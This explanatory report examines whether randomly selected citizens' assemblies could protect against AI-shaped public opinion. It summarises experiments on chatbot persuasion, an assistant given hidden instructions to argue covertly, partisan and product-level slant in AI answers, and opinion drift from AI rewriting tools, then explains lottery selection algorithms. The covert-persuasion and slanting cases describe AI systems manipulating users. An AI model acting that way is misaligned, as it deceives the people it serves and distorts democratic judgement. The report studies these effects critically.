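# Randomly selected citizens' assemblies as a safeguard against AI-shaped public opinion

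## What citizens' assemblies are and why they are proposed as protection

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually between 50 and 200, chosen by lottery to study a public question over several days or weekends and vote on recommendations. Choosing people for a public task by lottery, instead of by election or appointment, is called sortition. The practice has roots in ancient Athens, and governments have revived it since the 1980s, mostly to get advice on questions that divide parties or that politicians would rather avoid. Some scholars now propose assemblies as a response to AI-mediated information, which is information that AI systems select, rank, summarise, rewrite or generate. It makes up a growing share of what people read about politics, and an assembly might be a place where citizens can still form their own judgement.

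A citizens' assembly is one kind of mini-public, a randomly selected group that learns about a public question and discusses it. A citizens' jury does much the same work with fewer people. Names vary by country, and *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual from DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes assemblies, lists juries, panels and councils as other words for the same thing. In a deliberative poll, a format that the Stanford professor James Fishkin has promoted for about thirty years, members answer the same survey before and after their discussions, and the result is the measured change in their opinions. Unlike assembly members, they write no joint recommendations, so nobody can influence the result by drafting the text.

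Counts of these bodies differ. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded 733 processes between 1986 and October 2023. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide total at over 1,000. The gap between the two numbers is a poor measure of growth, because the higher figure covers schools, museums, banks and pension funds as well as governments, and rests partly on a dataset that DemocracyNext has yet to publish.

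### From invitation to report

Suppose that a national government wants advice on whether drivers should pay to enter large cities, and commissions an assembly of 100 members. The government sets the question, and DemocracyNext advises it to promise publicly that it will respond to the members' recommendations. It then hires an organiser, often a non-profit or a specialist firm, to run the assembly independently and make the final decisions on procedure. Securing the commitment and designing the process takes at least two months, and the lottery to select members can take two more. Budgets range from 47,500 dollars for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France.

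The organiser first invites between 2,000 and 30,000 people, picked at random from a population register, a postal list or whatever list is most complete. A second lottery among those who volunteer fills the 100 seats. This draw is stratified: the organiser sets targets for gender, age, place of residence and some marker of social position, such as education, and uses a selection algorithm to meet them. Young people, rural people and people on low incomes accept less often, so the organiser pays participants a fee, covers their travel costs and provides childcare to bring more of them in.

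A content group of experts and interested parties with differing views prepares a plain-language briefing of 50 to 200 pages on the problem, the question and what the government currently does. It also draws up the list of witnesses. In an assembly on road charges, these might include a transport economist, a shopkeepers' association and a disabled driver, each with the same amount of time to speak. Assembly members question the witnesses and can call more if they think a point of view is missing.

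Discussion alternates between the full assembly and small groups, where a facilitator makes sure everyone gets to speak. Journalists and researchers often watch the full sessions, while the small groups meet in private. DemocracyNext recommends at least four full days, and national assemblies have tended to run for 15 to 25 days.

The recommendations then go through several rounds of drafting, according to DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly*. Small groups write them, the full assembly reviews them, and the groups revise. The commissioner may see a draft and ask for clarification, but members decide the final wording. They vote on each recommendation separately, by show of hands if they like, and only those with at least 75 to 80 per cent support go into the report. Members present the report to the commissioner in person. DemocracyNext asks the commissioner to reply publicly, with reasons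 for each recommendation it rejects, and to report on progress after three months and every six months after that.

Even as its promoters describe it, this procedure leaves room for the commissioner and the government to influence the result. The commissioner writes the question, pays for the assembly, and sits on the project team that appoints the content group. The government reads the draft before the vote. The rules against outside influence are more explicit. Members' names stay private until the end so that lobbyists cannot reach or bribe them, organisers tell members which contacts from outsiders to report, and the briefing documents and recordings of witnesses go online for anyone to check.

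### Clogger and protected deliberation

In May 2023 a US senator asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether organisations could use language models to make voters behave in particular ways. Archon Fung, a political scientist, and Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, turned that question into a thought experiment in *How AI Could Take Over Elections* (2023). They imagined Clogger, a machine for hire whose only objective is to maximise the chance that its client wins an election.

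Clogger would use a language model to write separate messages for each voter, millions in all. Reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries things, gets feedback and does more of what worked, would make the messages better at changing votes. Over the campaign, new messages could take account of how the voter had reacted to earlier ones. Clogger's objective doesn't require the messages to be true, or even political. It might swamp the other side's likely voters with sports news so that they miss the campaign, or manipulate their social media groups so that friends and neighbours seem to support its client.

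Once one party bought such a machine, the other would have to follow with a rival, which Fung and Lessig call Dogger, and whoever had the more effective machine would win the election. The speeches, voting and counting would take place as usual. But people might have voted for reasons that had little to do with the winner's policies, so the result would carry no mandate for those policies.

Fung and Lessig use Clogger to make an argument about incentives, not a forecast, and they don't address one difficulty. Because ballots are secret and elections are rare, the machine would have to learn from substitutes such as polls, clicks and replies. Experiments are needed to measure how far real AI systems move opinion. The remedies Fung and Lessig proposed were stronger privacy law, regulation of campaign machines, and labels that tell voters when a bot is addressing them and why, not citizens'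 assemblies.

Lessig made the connection a year later in "Protected Democracy", an essay for a Stanford collection on AI and government. According to Stanford Law School's *The Digitalist Papers* (2024), the essay identifies two weak points of American democracy that AI will put pressure on: representatives' dependence on private money, and polarisation. Lessig calls his remedy "protected democratic deliberation". According to Solventum's *AI talk digitalist papers part 1 imagining the future shaped by AI* (2024), a random and representative sample of citizens would work through a policy question somewhat as a jury works through a case, and its recommendations could then go to the people for adoption. The abstract of the law journal version, Lessig's *Protected Democracy* (2025), likens the idea to citizens' assemblies. Lessig's *The Five Books That Could Save America* describes the threat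 more plainly, complaining that politicians chase campaign contributions, cable news appearances and retweets, and that media companies profit by making citizens ignorant and hostile to each other. His assembly would supplement elected government, unlike "lottocracy", a proposal by a few theorists to replace elected representatives with people chosen by lot.

Nathaniel Persily, a contributor to the Stanford volume and one of its faculty co-chairs, was less alarmed than some of the others. He argued that exaggerating AI's effect on the information people get could undermine trust in all media, which would harm democracy more than the occasional deepfake. If he is right, an assembly that advertises itself as protection from public debate corrupted by AI could add slightly to that distrust.

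### Why a hundred people might resist

The proposal needs a reason to think that a hundred people picked by lot would resist persuasion that works on an electorate. When Fung and Lessig's essay came up on Equality by Lot, a blog about sortition, one reader commented under the post *Fung and Lessig* to ask why citizens chosen this way would be any less open to individually targeted manipulation.

Advocates usually begin by pointing out that assembly members have no donors, no re-election to worry about and no party base to perform for, as the AI & Democracy Foundation's *Why focus on deliberative processes?* argues. Members do differ from politicians in this way, although they keep their ordinary interests. Some members of the road-charging assembly will own vans, and others will have children with asthma. But this difference protects much less against Clogger, because Clogger works on voters,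 who have no donors or re-election to worry about either.

Assemblies counter that kind of persuasion mainly with time and evidence. One voter among millions has little reason to spend forty hours studying road charges. An assembly member gets a fee for doing so, along with a briefing and witnesses to cross-examine. An afternoon of questions may expose a false claim that the member would have believed after a glance at a phone. A commenter on Equality by Lot fairly objected that somebody has to decide what counts as evidence and who presents it, which is a political choice. Another commenter suggested that opposing interests each assemble their facts and mark which ones they all accept, as the parties to a lawsuit do. This would be an improvement because it would divide the power to shape the evidence among rival groups, but it would not remove that power.

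The remaining premise is that people talk face to face. *Conversation Networks* (Roy, Lessig and Tang, 2025) describes a hypothetical town where residents trade insults online over a zoning law, then soften once they meet and begin to listen. The example illustrates the premise but provides no data for it, and talking in person has its own hazards, such as deference to confident speakers. Members also still have their phones when they go home between weekends. Keeping their names private protects them from messages aimed at them as members, but not from a campaign aimed at everybody, which will have reached them before the lottery. If the names leak, a hundred people are far easier to target than an electorate.

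From these premises the AI & Democracy Foundation concludes that such processes are "more robust to manipulation than most democratic alternatives". This is plausible as a comparison with elections, but it is inferred from how assemblies are designed and holds only as long as that design holds up. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025), written by a supporter of sortition, warns that assemblies as currently designed could become as polarised, insular and corrupt as elected legislatures. Theorists also disagree about how easily an interested party could control an assembly's outcome.

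Advocates of "election by jury", a scheme in which randomly selected citizens would hear the candidates and choose officials on everyone's behalf, go further and argue that a lottery gives the best possible alignment between those who decide and the public, because a random sample has no interests that the population does not have. They say any competence test would undermine this alignment by producing a group with interests of its own and giving power to whoever set the test. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* traces the underlying idea, that a legislature should resemble the people, through the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's concept of "descriptive representation" back to a 1789 speech in which Mirabeau compared a representative body to a map.

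The claim is true on average, because over many lotteries with full participation every group would get its proportional share of seats. But a single lottery can miss that share. If the public splits evenly on road charges, a random draw of 100 people will be off by ten points or more about one time in twenty. Real assemblies also seat only volunteers, and advocates of election by jury mostly favour compulsory service for that reason. A larger problem is that a representative sample shares the public's beliefs as well as its interests. If 70 per cent of the public has come to accept a falsehood, about 70 of the 100 members will arrive believing it.

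### Independent judgement

An assembly could therefore represent the public very well and still offer no protection. To be a safeguard, it needs members with independent judgement, which has three parts that can fail separately.

Interested parties must not steer the members. Suppose a company that sells toll cameras pays for the road-charging assembly and suggests most of the witnesses. The members then hear a lot about how to charge drivers and almost nothing about better buses, even if every fact in the briefing is correct and every member is sincere.

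Their errors must also be separate from the public's. Even if nobody interferes with the assembly, the search summaries most people read might have spent a year overstating how many shops closed in cities that brought in charges. Members would then arrive with the same mistake as the public, and it would survive if the content group shared it and no witness corrected it. This is a shared bias, an error that pushes most people the same way, and adding more opinions does not cancel it. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority voting, shows how large the effect can be. If each of 101 members has a 60 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and they err independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If a common falsehood lowers each member's chance to 45 per cent, the majority will be right only about 16 per cent of the time,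 and a larger assembly would do worse. An assembly can agree with the public and still meet the requirement for separate errors, provided that good evidence could have changed its mind.

Members must also be able to give their reasons as their own. Suppose a small group, short of time, asks a chatbot to draft its recommendation on exemptions. The text is fluent and sensible, and it passes with 80 per cent. When the minister asks why taxis are exempt and home carers are not, no member can explain. Nobody has steered the group, and the recommendation may even be right, but the judgement in it is not the members'. Members can still borrow arguments, and one who takes over an economist's argument and can defend it has made it her own. Chwalisz and colleagues, who count giving reasons among the basic requirements of deliberation, raise the harder case of a tool that produces a measurably better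 recommendation, when members understand why it is better but could not have produced it themselves. They see no single answer. If the only test is whether the reasons are the members' own, such a recommendation could pass, as long as members can defend it under hostile questioning without going back to the tool.

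## How AI systems move public opinion, and by how much

An assembly's members come from the public, so AI systems may have helped to form their opinions before they arrive. In a national debate about road charges, an AI system could influence a van driver in three ways. A chatbot could argue to her that the charges are fair. An assistant could answer her questions with accurate facts that mostly favour one side. A writing tool could polish a neighbour's post about the charges before she reads it, and make it a little more enthusiastic than he intended. She would probably notice the chatbot's argument, but she would notice that the facts were one-sided only if she knew what the assistant had left out. She would have little reason to suspect the post, because it has her neighbour's name on it.

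Researchers know most about the effects of chatbots that argue, because they can ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation. For AI systems that select or rewrite text, researchers mostly measure the slant of the text and use inference or mathematical models to estimate its effect on readers.

### How many people use AI for news and elections

According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10 per cent of people now get news from chatbots every week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. The figures come from the institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Only 1 per cent call AI their main source of news. Use is higher among the young (17 per cent in the youngest age group, 5 per cent in the oldest), among people who follow the news closely, and at both political extremes.

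About a third of these users ask chatbots to summarise the news, and a similar share ask whether a news source is reliable. In the second case, the chatbot influences which outlets people believe as well as what they read. Among chatbot users, 44 per cent trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users.

Estimates of how many Americans use AI chatbots for election information range from 8 to 40 per cent, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by researchers at Princeton. The researchers note that the answer depends on how pollsters ask. The low figure is from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, whose *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported in October that 8 per cent of adults were using chatbots for this purpose. The high figure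 is from a report by the National Conference on Citizenship, a civic non-profit, and the Carter Center.

Pew's question covered only chatbots and only the 2026 elections. Its other surveys found higher figures when the question was broader. In February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 13 per cent of adults used chatbots to get news, but 42 per cent used them to search for information. A voter who asks a chatbot a week before polling day what a road charge would cost her might not think of that as news or as election information.

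Estimates of chatbot use also depend on who counts as a user. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in August 2025, 9 per cent of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16 per cent did so rarely, so the share is 9 or 25 per cent depending on whether rare users are included. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 poll by the firm Change Research that asked about intentions instead, and found that 15 per cent of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots.

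Survey questions about chatbots also miss people who read AI-written text without looking for it. In Pew's February survey, 60 per cent of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that by December, 77 per cent came across them at least sometimes. *Voters are using AI to fact check* points out that many voters who read such a summary will think they simply googled something. If AI is giving most of the public the same mistaken belief, search summaries are a more likely route than chatbots because they reach many more people. However, the big persuasion experiments have all used chatbots.

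### Chatbots that argue

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The researchers told each model which side to take. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

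To test whether conversation itself mattered, the researchers gave some participants a 200-word persuasive text by the same model instead. A single nine-minute conversation moved opinion 41 per cent more than the text did when the model was GPT-4o, and 52 per cent more when it was GPT-4.5. The shift was roughly ten points on the scale, compared with seven for the text. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained, or about four points.

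Clogger, the imaginary campaign machine from the previous section, would write a separate message for each voter. These experiments suggest that such tailoring makes messages only slightly more persuasive. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added 0.43 points on average. Telling it to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive, and training it specifically to persuade also helped. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A campaign that trained a chatbot only to persuade would probably get one that made more false claims, even if nobody at the campaign intended it.

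Telling a model to use many facts may not always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same instruction to do so, which made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT considerably less so. They also compared chatbots with a campaign video advertisement on whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3 points on average. Some of this difference may be due to longer exposure, since the chatbots wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation and the video lasted a minute at most.

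Chatbots can also get people to act, which is different from changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had chatbots ask British participants to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The chatbot instructions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A petition against road charges could therefore grow very fast while opinion about them hardly moved, misleading a government that treated signatures as a measure of opinion.

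All of these participants were taking paid surveys on a topic the researchers had chosen. Outside a survey, a conversation with a chatbot turns to politics only if the user or the chatbot brings it up, and a chatbot that does so may annoy the user.

### Covert argument in everyday use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot mostly for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving participants four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

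The first group kept the ordinary assistant. The second got a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject would fit naturally into the conversation. The third used the ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then, during the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

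Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, about a basic income of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. The covert assistant would have shifted the vote by one percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 0.034 effect is barely statistically significant, and the one-point shift could be due to chance.

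The assistant had few chances to raise basic income and did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Forty per cent of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had picked an issue close to everyday talk about jobs and money, paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen after exposure proved low. Correcting for the people who never saw the argument doubles the estimated effect to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of 0.36.

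When the assistant did raise basic income, the sentences that named it came to about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and appeared within an answer about something else. Repetition doesn't seem to have made up for this. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the assistant would find. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive exchanges as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

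The assistant could persuade people once they were discussing a subject with it. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid users to talk to it about social media and, without telling them, instructed it to take a favourable view with half of them. Those users' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.101 three weeks later. Users' attention to the subject seems to have mattered a lot.

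Timing somewhat exaggerates the contrast between covert and open persuasion. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as much in a month as the effects did in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations would remain, which is still about four times the covert effect.

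People with the covert assistant also rated it slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried harder to persuade users would lose customers. This is plausible for a chatbot that people can easily replace, but less so for an assistant built into their phone or their employer's software.

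The experiment is good evidence that a hidden instruction to argue for one policy has little effect over eight weeks. It covered a single issue on which few Americans have firm views, so the effect could be even smaller on abortion or in a presidential election. But a determined company could have a larger effect. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions and did not train the model to be persuasive, and participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. The experiment also tested only a chatbot that slips in arguments, so it does not show what effect biased sources, slanted search summaries or rewritten messages would have.

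The experiment also pushed some participants one way and some the other, because each got arguments against their own view. A company with a preferred policy would push everybody the same way. A one-point shift in a single direction could decide a close referendum, and an assembly drawn at random from the public would reflect the same shift.

### Assistants that select and slant information

Someone who asks an assistant about an election gives it the opening that the covert chatbot rarely found. Such questions are a small part of AI use. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures from its developer, Anthropic, cited by Velez and colleagues. But the people who ask want an answer, and many cannot easily tell what it leaves out.

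Plain errors are the easiest fault to find in chatbots' answers. Just before the midterms, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 57 per cent of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes.

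Omissions are harder to catch, because an answer can be correct in every sentence and still fail to direct the reader to the best place to check it. The States United Democracy Center, an American non-profit, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that they directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Most users don't check often anyway. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9 per cent of people used chatbots for news, but only 4 per cent said they always or often clicked through to the original source.

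To measure political slant in the answers that real users get, the Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the last days before the midterms, each user put a set of election questions to ChatGPT through their own account. They asked every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. The repeats showed the researchers how much answers vary when the memory setting stays the same. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), without access to the memory setting.

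Turning on ChatGPT's memory changed the slant of its answers by 0.12 standard deviations more than ordinary variation did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, the answers moved towards the user's own party. The slant came from what the answers emphasised; raters found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The change could be much larger in individual cases. One Michigan Democrat, who cared most about protecting democracy, got a balanced answer with the memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate with it on.

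These results are preliminary, and they describe the AI's answers, so they don't show whether anybody's opinion changed. The average slant is also very small. Its direction is more interesting than its size, because a slant towards each user's own side pushes Democrats and Republicans apart and largely cancels out in the average. Members of an assembly could therefore start further apart, but they would not all share the same mistake.

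A slant built into a product for all its users could do that. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found such a slant in "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to add context to other people's posts. They recreated the feature from X's published instructions and ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Each run returned three statements of context, for a total of 1,170, and another AI model classified each statement's position.

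Of Grok's statements about pro-choice posts, 35 per cent supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. Most of its statements about pro-life posts were supportive, and 4 per cent were opposed. After adjusting for repeated measurements of the same posts, the researchers estimate that Grok supported pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones.

They then removed X's four guidelines for a good explanation one at a time. Most of the bias came from one guideline, which told Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for unapologetically unfashionable). Without it, the remaining bias was too small to distinguish from chance. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have intended to affect what Grok said on the subject. But a company could use such a line on purpose, and few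 readers would see it. X does publish its instructions, which made this test possible.

The audit covered one topic, using posts from 2016, and does not establish how many people who press the button change their minds. It does show that a platform can slant the information around a contested subject with a single sentence of instructions, without retraining the model.

### Tools that rewrite what people tell each other

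For more than two years, until 2026, LinkedIn offered its users an AI tool that improved their posts. To see how such tools affect opinions, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models from five families to improve people's social media posts, or to draft posts from people's arguments, on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers then scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

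The models shifted the opinions anyway. They nudged posts in favour of gun control and against atheism, for example, and models from different companies mostly shifted posts in the same direction, perhaps because their developers trained them on much of the same text. If so, competition between companies would do little to cancel the bias. A model's stated opinions are an unreliable guide to its edits. The models' answers to questions about atheism were favourable, but their edits tended to make posts less so, and an auditor who only asked for the models' views would have missed the effect.

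Each of these edits is small, and a writer might reasonably accept one. Their effect on public opinion depends on whether many small edits add up as people read each other's edited posts and write new ones. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this with a mathematical model that extends an older model of social influence by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen. In the older model, people keep some attachment to their original opinion and otherwise move towards the opinions around them.

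In the model, everyone's opinion is a number between 0 and 1. In each round, a person forms a new opinion by averaging two things: the opinion they started with, which gets a weight of λ (their stubbornness), and the opinions they see other people express, which get the remaining 1 − λ. Without AI, what they see is what others think. With AI, the tool rewrites each opinion x before anyone sees it:

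opinion seen = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

Here ν is the opinion that the tool treats as neutral, and m is the share of the writer's opinion that survives the edit. Putting the two steps together gives:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × m × others' average opinion + (1 − λ) × (1 − m) × ν

The last term has the same effect as giving everyone one extra acquaintance who always holds opinion ν and is never influenced by anyone. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this acquaintance an "invisible neighbor".

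Suppose the subject is road charges, and opinions range from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour). Everyone gives equal weight to everyone else, and the average opinion starts at 0.5. The tool's neutral point is ν = 0.7, it keeps nine tenths of each writer's opinion (m = 0.9), and people are not very stubborn (λ = 0.1). One pass through the tool raises the average by 0.02, to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52.

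Over many rounds the shift grows. Each person's new opinion now consists of 10 per cent original opinion, 81 per cent other people's opinions and 9 per cent invisible neighbour. The average stops moving when it reaches a value a that reproduces itself:

a = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.81 × a + 0.09 × 0.7

Solving this gives a = 0.113 / 0.19, or about 0.595. The public has moved by about 0.095, nearly five times the effect of a single edit. The bias accumulates because people absorb some of it from the posts they read, write it into their own posts, and then run those through the tool too. About half the shift happens in the first three or four rounds.

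Stubbornness is the only thing that limits the shift in opinion, so the result depends heavily on it. With λ = 0.3 and everything else unchanged, the final shift is about 0.038. With λ = 0.5 it is about 0.018, slightly less than the effect of one edit. In general, the final shift is the single-edit shift multiplied by (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)), provided that everyone is equally stubborn and each person exerts as much total influence as they receive.

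Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, in which only some users edited their posts with AI. They assigned the users' opinions and stubbornness at random, and based the edits on the pattern they had measured in one of the language models. When 60 per cent of users edited their posts on abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias of a single edit. The shift was largest when the two sides were almost equal in number and the tool favoured the slightly smaller one.

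These results come from a model that simulates how people change their minds. The connections between users are real, and so are the edits from which the researchers estimated the tool's bias, but people's responses come from a formula that moves them a little towards every opinion they see, however mildly it differs from their own. The experiment by Velez and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, since short mentions of basic income had little effect even when the assistant repeated them. But those mentions came from a chatbot, and people may give more weight to a post from someone they know. The model also leaves out what people learn about road charges from newspapers and their own bills.

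The mix of people in a group may also matter. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions with language models playing all the participants. They found that a neutral AI adviser had more effect in like-minded groups than in mixed ones, and offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. If it holds for people, it would be encouraging for citizens' assemblies, which are mixed by design. For rewriting tools, Tsirtsis and colleagues propose a large study of users on a real platform, which could measure how far opinion moves when thousands of people read each other's writing after the same tool has rewritten it.

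## Random selection: what the lottery removes and what it lets through

The organiser fills the 100 seats on the road-charging assembly by holding two lotteries, one for invitations and one for seats. Drawing just 100 names from the population register would not work, because most of those people would say no and, unlike jurors, they cannot be compelled to serve. The people invited decide for themselves whether to volunteer, and the second lottery has to make up for the unrepresentative group that results.

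### Who answers the invitation

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 2 and 5 per cent of invited people typically volunteer. *Overcoming hurdles to participation*, by ifok, a German firm that runs such assemblies, puts the share below 10 per cent in most cases. Most people ignore the letter or decline without giving a reason, so organisers know little about why they stay away.

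University graduates accept invitations more often than other people, and opinions about the topic can make an even larger difference. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, with figures based on a real panel, in which 20 per cent of the population is less concerned about climate change but only 4 of the 100 volunteers are. A less concerned person is therefore about one sixth as likely to volunteer as a more concerned one.

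A plain draw from such a pool would seat hardly anyone from the smaller group. Organisers prevent this with quotas, which set a minimum and a maximum number of seats for each group. In an example from *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023), 18 per cent of the public is not very concerned about climate change, so an organiser might require between 16 and 20 such people on a panel of 100. A quota corrects the number of people from a group, but it can't make them typical of it. Someone who cares little about the climate but gives up several weekends to discuss it may differ from the many equally unconcerned people who threw the invitation away.

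Quotas also correct only for the characteristics the organiser asks about. Suppose the public splits evenly on road charges and the organiser sends out 10,000 letters. If 4 per cent of supporters and 3 per cent of opponents volunteer, the pool will contain 200 supporters and 150 opponents, so 57 per cent of it will favour the charges. Quotas for age, gender and education would leave most of that gap. A campaign with no access to the draw could try to create such a gap by telling its supporters to accept if invited. Chatbots might be good at this, since in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues they mostly got existing supporters to act. A quota for opinions on road charges would close the gap if volunteers answered truthfully.

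### How Leximin shares out the seats

Quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance. If 4 volunteers compete for 2 seats and 96 for 8, each person in the small group has a 50 per cent chance and each person in the large group about 8 per cent. With six or seven overlapping quotas, the chances are harder to work out and depend on the selection algorithm.

Older algorithms picked members one at a time, using rules meant to avoid breaking a quota later. They usually found a valid panel but did not control each volunteer's chance of being on it. Leximin, which Flanigan and colleagues introduced in 2021, calculates those chances first. It assigns probabilities to panels that meet all the quotas so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of selection has as high a chance as possible. It then raises the next lowest chance as far as the quotas allow without reducing that minimum,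 and continues until every chance is set. A random draw with these probabilities then picks one panel.

In a small example, two seats must go to one man and one woman, one of them from the city and the other from the country. The volunteers are three city women, two country men, one city man and one country woman. Only two kinds of pair meet the quotas: a city woman with a country man, or the city man with the country woman. Leximin draws the city man and the country woman a quarter of the time, so each has a 25 per cent chance. The three city women share the other 75 per cent, so they also have 25 per cent each. Raising the chance of any of these five people would push someone else's below 25 per cent. The two country men also share 75 per cent, which Leximin divides equally, at 37.5 per cent each.

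Real pools are too large for anyone to list every valid panel. The number of ways to choose 100 people from 1,000 volunteers has 140 digits. Leximin's software therefore starts with a few valid panels and keeps adding the one that would improve the chances most, until no further panel would help. This method is called column generation.

Flanigan and colleagues used ten real panels from six organisations to compare Leximin with the algorithm previously used by the Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit that recruits assemblies. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4 per cent. The older algorithm gave at least one of these volunteers a chance of 0.03 per cent or less, while Leximin gave each of them at least 2.6 per cent. In nine of the ten panels, the older algorithm gave some people almost no chance, usually those who belonged to several overrepresented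 groups at once. They could not have made up for this by volunteering more readily, because with response rates of 2 to 5 per cent, nobody can be a hundred times as likely to volunteer as the average person.

Leximin also allows a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the algorithm's output into a list of 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines picked the three digits live. Each volunteer could see how many of the panels included them. To pack the assembly, an organiser would have had to tamper with the pool, the quotas or the list before the draw.

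### Volunteers who lie

An organiser can check a volunteer's age and address but not how worried she is about the climate. In an example from Flanigan and colleagues, two of ten seats are reserved for less concerned people. A concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for the other eight seats and has a chance of about 8 per cent. If she claims to be unconcerned, she competes with four others for two seats, and her chance rises to 40 per cent. If she wins, she also takes a seat from the group she pretended to join. She needs no inside information, because anyone can guess that people who don't care about climate change rarely volunteer to discuss it.

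No algorithm can remove this incentive entirely, since quotas have to give scarce groups better odds. But Leximin can make it much stronger. Suppose half the seats on the road-charging assembly must go to graduates and half to opponents of the charges. Almost all the volunteers are graduates who support the charges. The rest are a few non-graduates who support them and a few graduates who oppose them, so nobody is a non-graduate opponent. The graduates who support the charges then have no chance of selection, because a panel can include one of them only if it also includes a non-graduate opponent. If one of them falsely registers as a non-graduate opponent, the others can have seats, but only on panels that include her. Leximin raises the lowest chances first, so it puts her on every panel.

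This is a worst case, which assumes a liar knows exactly who else has volunteered. But in experiments with eight real datasets, Leximin remained easy to manipulate even when the pool was large. Flanigan and colleagues proposed limiting the highest chance of a seat instead of raising the lowest. This works well against liars as long as the pool is large, but it often leaves many honest volunteers with no chance of a seat.

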